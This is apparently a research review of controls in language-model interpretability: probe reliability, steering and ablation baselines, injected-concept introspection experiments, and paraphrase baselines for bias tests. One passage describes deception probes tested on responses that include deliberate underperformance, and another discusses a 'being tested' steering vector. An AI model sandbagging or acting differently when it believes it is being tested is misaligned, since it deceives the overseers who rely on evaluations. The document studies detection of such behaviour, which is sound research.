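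The claim has passed a fairly mild test. Noël didn't run the stricter control with meaningless directions, which would have required running the study's contrasting prompts on all 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The reanalysis didn't vary the framings either. A correlation of 0.561 has a p-value of about 0.03 if the 15 models are independent, but they come from a few model families, so the evidence is weaker than that p-value implies.

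Manek's other main claim, that the highest-scoring layer moves as models get larger, is less well supported. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% in the most extreme one. Many layers score nearly the same, so small changes in the data determine which one scores highest. The best layer may still shift with model size, but these data can't establish that.

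### Changing the analysis instead of the prompts

Two researchers can use the same prompts and still get different scores, because published methods leave out details. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit one published description. They differed in which layers could be chosen as the best, whether the average included whitespace and the start-of-text token, whether long prompts were cut short, and how the file marked line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. The estimated reliability was 0.526 with the version held fixed and 0.041 when the result had to hold across versions.

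Small formatting details can change a result. In Noël's work, a different code for line breaks once changed the tokens and reversed the sign of a headline result. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the null floor was 0.148 with one prompt format and 0.206 with the other, so its published score of 0.211 was either two standard deviations above the floor or barely above it.

The rule for averaging tokens can reverse the effect of a control. In a small experiment from September 2026, a researcher trained probes on honest and deceptive role-play and tested them on 912 multiple-choice responses, including cases of deliberate underperformance. The control replaced each response with a short fixed sentence that gave the same answer. The figures are AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

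| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

When the probe averages over the whole response, the fixed sentence brings it closer to chance, which suggests that the original format caused much of the reversed ranking. When the probe averages over only the last four tokens, the fixed sentence creates a reversed ranking that wasn't there before. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The experiment trained a separate probe for each averaging rule, so this difference reflects both the choice of tokens and the training. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had justified the deceptive label, so it changed more than the format.

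The narrow interval illustrates Clark's point. It comes from resampling the 912 responses while keeping the fixed sentence, the model and the two trained probes the same, so it supports a claim about this sentence in this model. In an earlier test on Gemma-2-9B, the same sentence hardly changed the score averaged over the whole response.

Other results are less sensitive. When Noël used only the last token instead of the average, the cosine between directions from different pairs of framings was 0.352, close to the original 0.375. If researchers report the result under each reasonable version of the analysis, readers can see which conclusions depend on the choice of version.

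A version of an analysis chosen because it gave the best result may not do as well on new prompts. Noël recommended leaving out the first and last layers because this seemed to make comparisons between models more reliable. But the same data had both suggested and supported the recommendation, so Noël tested it on new framings with the expected direction fixed in advance. The estimated change in reliability lay anywhere from −0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the recommendation.

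## Do intervention experiments need the same controls?

A signal that appears on new prompts and under other versions of the analysis may still have no effect on what the model does. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether its output changes. Confounds can explain a change in output as easily as they can explain a difference in probe scores.

### Adding and removing a direction

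Write $\hat v$ for a direction scaled to length one. Steering adds a multiple of it to an activation $h$, and ablation removes the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\hat v \qquad\text{and}\qquad h'=h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength. In the earlier two-number example, the exam-minus-chat direction was (0.6, 0.8), so an activation of (2, 6) scores 6. Steering with $\alpha = 5$ changes the activation to (5, 10), which scores 11, and ablation changes it to (−1.6, 1.2), which scores 0.

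That direction contained only length and layout, so any effect on the output would come from those. A large vector can also disturb the model enough to change its answers, regardless of what the vector represents, and some vectors make "yes" more likely after any question. Each of these explanations needs its own control.

| Control | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| A random vector of the same length | Whether any disturbance of that size would have the effect |
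| A vector for an unrelated concept | Whether the effect depends on the named concept |
| The same vector with an unrelated question | Whether the vector favours an answer regardless of the question |
| A new probe after ablation | Whether the ablation removed the information |

Suppose steering with the "being tested" vector raises the share of harmful requests that a model refuses from 10% to 30%. If a cookery vector with the same norm raises it to 27%, only 3 points of the 20-point rise are specific to the "being tested" vector. Baldelli and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction when they compared real scores with random ones. The cookery vector is a stricter control than a random vector, for the same reason that random directions are an easy baseline for a probe to beat.

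### Did the ablation remove the information?

A model may use a property even if ablating a direction for it doesn't change the output. *Refit the Probe* gives an example in which a model stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and a probe reads the first copy. Ablation leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy. The model's performance collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second, and neither outcome shows whether the model needs $y$.

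The paper reports this pattern in small models that track the state of a sequence, such as how deeply its brackets are nested. On the bracket task, ablating the probe's direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third of its original value, yet a new probe trained on the altered activations still had perfect accuracy.

A more thorough method removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then deletes all of them at once. Deleting many directions can itself do damage, so the paper's control was to delete random subspaces of the same dimension. Deleting the probe directions cut the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while deleting the random subspaces cut it by less than 3%. One of the two was a Mamba model that tracked whether a string of bits had an odd number of ones. Ablating a single direction had lowered its accuracy by only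 0.02%, which had suggested that the model didn't rely on the information the probe found.

This method can still leave behind information that only a nonlinear probe can read. It can also remove too much. If lettered options predict the exam label, deleting every direction that predicts the label also deletes information about the options, and a drop in performance might come from that loss.

### Can a model detect a concept injected into its activations?

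The need for controls is clearest in a debate about whether models can notice changes to their own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) computed a vector for each of 50 words. The vector for "bread" was the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", minus the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added a word's vector at one layer from just before the question until the end of the reply.

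A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect an injected concept and named it correctly. The claim also had to come before the first mention of the concept, because a steered model tends to talk about the concept and could work out from its own words that something had happened. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its false positive rate is unlikely to be much above 3%.

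Lindsey tested several simpler explanations:

- **A general tendency to say yes.** The same vectors didn't increase the rate of "yes" on unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no".
- **Any disturbance of the activations.** Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in the main analysis. The model then claimed detection in 9 of 100 trials.
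- **An urge to mention the concept.** The model might say yes because this lets it talk about bread. Lindsey added an instruction to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18% of 50 trials.

The nine detections with random vectors are false positives if the claim is that the model recognises a particular concept, but successes if the claim is only that it notices a disturbance, because Lindsey did change the activations.

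The unrelated questions are a weak control if researchers only count "yes" answers, because the count can miss a large bias. Suppose a vector adds 3.5 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. If the model initially gives "yes" a 1.8% chance on the injection question, that chance rises to 38%. On an unrelated question where "yes" starts at 0.005%, it rises to only 0.17%, which a researcher would probably miss in 100 trials. Measuring the change in log-odds directly is better.

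### The same rise on questions about breathing underwater

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it read a sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. They measured the logit (raw score) for "YES" minus the logit for "NO", which is the log-odds of "YES" against "NO".

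Without an injection, the difference was −3.96. The strongest injection at layer 0 raised it by 3.19. On a measure that corrects for the model's initial preference for "NO", detection accuracy was 97.3%, although the average difference was still negative, at −0.77. The same injection also raised the difference by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The net effect is

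$$3.19-3.22=-0.03$$

The average net effect over 40 combinations of layer and strength was −0.01, with a spread of 0.03. The table gives averages over the five strengths.

| Layer of injection | Change on the injection question | Change on factual questions | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 | −0.01 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| 12 | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.01 |
| 24 | −0.42 | −0.41 | −0.01 |

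From layer 8 onwards, injection made "YES" less likely on both kinds of question, so the bias isn't always towards "YES". But the probability of "YES" changed by nearly the same amount on both kinds at every layer, so there is no evidence of detection on this task. Such close agreement is surprising because the size of the shift varied a lot between control questions in other studies, so the test is worth repeating with more varied questions.

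Hahami and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.999 between the two changes, but this is less informative than the net effect. If the increase on the injection question had always been twice the increase on the factual ones, the correlation would have been 1 despite a large net effect.

The model did much better when it had to say which of ten sentences contained the injection. Its accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% by chance, and it picked the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A bias towards "YES" can't explain these results. But an injection might make a sentence stand out and lead the model to name it in answer to many questions. The researchers kept the sentences the same and moved the injection between them, which controls for content and position but not for this possibility. A control equivalent to the underwater question would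 use the same injections but ask which of the ten sentences is the most formal.

### What does a correlation of 0.999 mean?

The follow-up paper *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports the correlation of 0.999 twice and draws opposite conclusions from it. The main text compares the injection question with factual controls in the same model, over the same grid of 40 layer and strength combinations. The average difference between the change on the injection question and the change on the controls is −0.006, with a spread of 0.033. The paper concludes that this yes-or-no test is confounded in small models.

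An appendix describes a different experiment, with three layers, injection strengths from 5 to 250, and a control question about whether 1+1=3. It reports the same three numbers, but gives −0.006 as the average change on the control question alone, and concludes from this that the model's "yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection.

That conclusion would be reasonable if "yes" had become much more likely on the injection question and hardly changed on the control. But the identical numbers suggest that the −0.006 is the difference between the two questions, carried over from the main experiment. A correlation of 0.999 would also be unlikely if the control had barely changed, because its tiny fluctuations would have to follow the large change on the injection question almost perfectly.

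A high correlation with the control doesn't support a claim of detection in either case. It suggests that the same process changes both answers, so the main text's conclusion follows. The appendix experiment might still provide evidence of detection, but only if its results differ between the two questions.

The paper also reports results for models trained to locate injections, and these need comparing with chance too. Training raised the average localisation accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama from 9.6% to 60.6%, where chance is 10%. According to the paper, the ability transferred to comparing the strengths of two injections, where a variant of the training raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 52.2%. Chance on that task is 50%, so the trained model's average is hardly better than guessing, although accuracy reached 100% for some combinations of layer and strength.

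### Control questions that the model is unsure about

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference between injection questions and factual controls. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct during the first turn of a conversation and stopped steering before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only through the altered activations stored from that turn. When the prompt included a document about how models might introspect, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%.

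| Kind of question | Example | Largest change in the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| About the injection | Whether someone injected a concept | 39.1 points |
| Factual | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | Less than 0.2 points |
| Ambiguous | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| Confusing | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |

The factual controls don't rule out a general bias towards "yes". The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is an increase of about 4.4 in log-odds, which would take a factual question from 0.001% to only 0.08%. The ambiguous questions are a better test, because the same increase would take them from 50% to almost 99%. Their rates changed by at most 8 percentage points, so a uniform bias can't explain the result, provided that the individual questions each start near 50%.

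In several conditions, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the injection question, so injection might make "yes" more likely mainly on questions that the model finds difficult. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that these controls can't establish introspection. They found that random noise of the same size had almost no effect, which is evidence against a generic disturbance. But concept vectors could disturb answers to difficult questions more than noise does, without the model detecting anything.

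In a further experiment, the model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best of 24 combinations of prompts, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, out of a possible 3.17. The model never identified cats or bread. Steering towards a concept could also simply make that concept's number on the list more likely. A useful control would be to show the same list and ask which word is the most pleasant.

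Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The document about introspection raised balanced accuracy from 50.1% to 69.6% in Qwen-32B but lowered it from 75.2% to 37.9% in Llama-3.3-70B. With a vaguer question, a block of meaningless filler text produced the best result, 84%. As with the framings that announce a test, a result from one prompt is weak evidence about the model in general.

### Apples, hands and a prompt that was too long

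A model could detect a change without identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), Qwen3-235B reported detecting an injected concept in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, but they weren't.

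Other experiments also separated detecting an injection from identifying the concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering before the reply began, Qwen claimed detection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Correct guesses seem to depend partly on the vector making the model talk about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald raise the same objection to the list experiment in *Latent Introspection*. The activations may still contain information about the concept, but the model's claim to detect something may not depend on that information.

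The evidence that these claims reflect detection depends on the control questions. Under steering, Qwen seldom said "yes" to most unrelated questions, though it claimed a special interest in fruit in 22.7% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald then asked absurd questions in the same form as the injection question, including the statement that the event would happen in half of the trials. At one setting where detection claims were common, the model said that it could feel its hands in 29% of coherent replies, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind in 16%. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either absurd claim, so some evidence of detection remains, but much less than the factual questions alone suggest.

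They also showed the model a transcript and asked whether the *other* model in the transcript had received an injection. The steering affected only the model that answered, so that model had no evidence about the other one. At many layers it said "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. At some early layers it said "yes" much less often about the other model, and an earlier version of the paper presented this gap as evidence that models have direct access to their own states.

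The transcript made the prompt about the other model much longer. When Lederman and Mahowald used similarly long prompts to ask the model about itself, it also claimed detection much less often at these layers. They concluded that length had caused the gap. When they asked a short question about another model, the rate of "yes" answers was much closer to the rate for questions about the model itself, though often still significantly lower. The remaining difference supports their original interpretation, but they are less confident in it because the results are sensitive to the prompt and the short version used an unfamiliar conversation format.

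### How far does robustness across prompts help?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-authored, tested seven prompts in Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Detection rates were moderate, with no false positives, for the original prompt, one that let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and one that told it to be sceptical. A prompt with hints and one that didn't mention injections gave fewer detections and more false positives. In Gemma, changing or removing the user and assistant roles usually lowered detection without causing false positives, but the model made false claims when the prompt turned the exchange into a story.

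These results make it unlikely that one peculiar wording produced the effect, but they don't rule out a bias that appears only under injection, because trials without an injection can't reveal it. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

The paper also tested whether some concept vectors simply point along a direction that favours "yes". If they did, reversing a vector would reverse its effect. The paper subtracted one concept's vector from another's and tested both the difference and its reverse. In 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, both triggered detection, which a single "yes" direction can't explain. In another test, the paper exchanged the part of each vector that best distinguished easily detected concepts from the rest. This lowered detection of the easy ones from 66.1% to 39.0%. Exchanging the remainder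 of each vector instead lowered it to 44.4%.

This is good evidence against the simplest linear explanation. A nonlinear bias could still produce the pattern, for instance if any sufficiently unusual activation made the model agree with strange statements about itself. The hands and cow questions test that more directly.

Overall, the yes-or-no results from Llama-3.1-8B provide no evidence of detection, but the larger models show an effect beyond their controls. It is unclear how much of that effect comes from noticing a change, because the controls most similar to the injection question also produce the most false claims.

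### Comparing an edited prompt with a paraphrase

Editing a prompt is also an intervention. In counterfactual prompting, a researcher changes one detail, such as a patient's gender, and attributes any change in the answer to that detail. But every edit also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%.

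The 0.8-point difference corresponds to about seven questions. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives an approximate 95% interval from −2 to 4 points, so gender might still have a small effect of its own, but the 14.9% isn't evidence of one.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from changing 5% of the tokens to changing 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore asked a language model for paraphrases that changed almost the same share of tokens as the edit. For each original prompt $p_i$, they compared the edited version $p_i'$ with the paraphrase $p_i''$:

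$$\Delta_i=d(p_i,p_i')-d(p_i,p_i'')$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart the model's answer probabilities are for two prompts. A one-sided paired $t$-test then checks whether the average $\Delta_i$ is above zero. For the overall share of changed answers, a bootstrap resamples the prompts and keeps each edit with its paraphrase.

They applied this to MedPerturb, a dataset that an earlier study had used to argue that models are sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant after correction, and none involved gender. All five came from adding expressive language to prompts for the smaller of two Llama models. They covered two medical questions measured in several ways, so they amount to roughly two findings.

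Repeated runs of the original prompt would have been too lenient a control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit made more difference than rerunning the prompt did, but 12 of those 14 failed the comparison with a paraphrase.

With only 100 patient descriptions, the study could have missed modest effects. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison stricter than intended. But the method did detect an obvious effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase.

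Comparing only the size of the changes can miss a small but consistent effect. Suppose an edit always lowers a score by 0.5, while paraphrases raise or lower it by 1 equally often. The paraphrases cause larger changes, but their average effect is zero, whereas the edit's is −0.5.

Yang and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the person in a biography to a woman lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer, because the log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20 across biographies. The gender change altered the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

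DiscrimEval tests for discrimination in decisions such as lending. In a reanalysis using Llama models, demographic edits changed the log-odds by as much as 1.00, yet none of 14 comparisons significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Because the reanalysis used different models, it doesn't overturn the benchmark's original finding of discrimination in Claude 2.0, but that finding needs a paraphrase baseline too.
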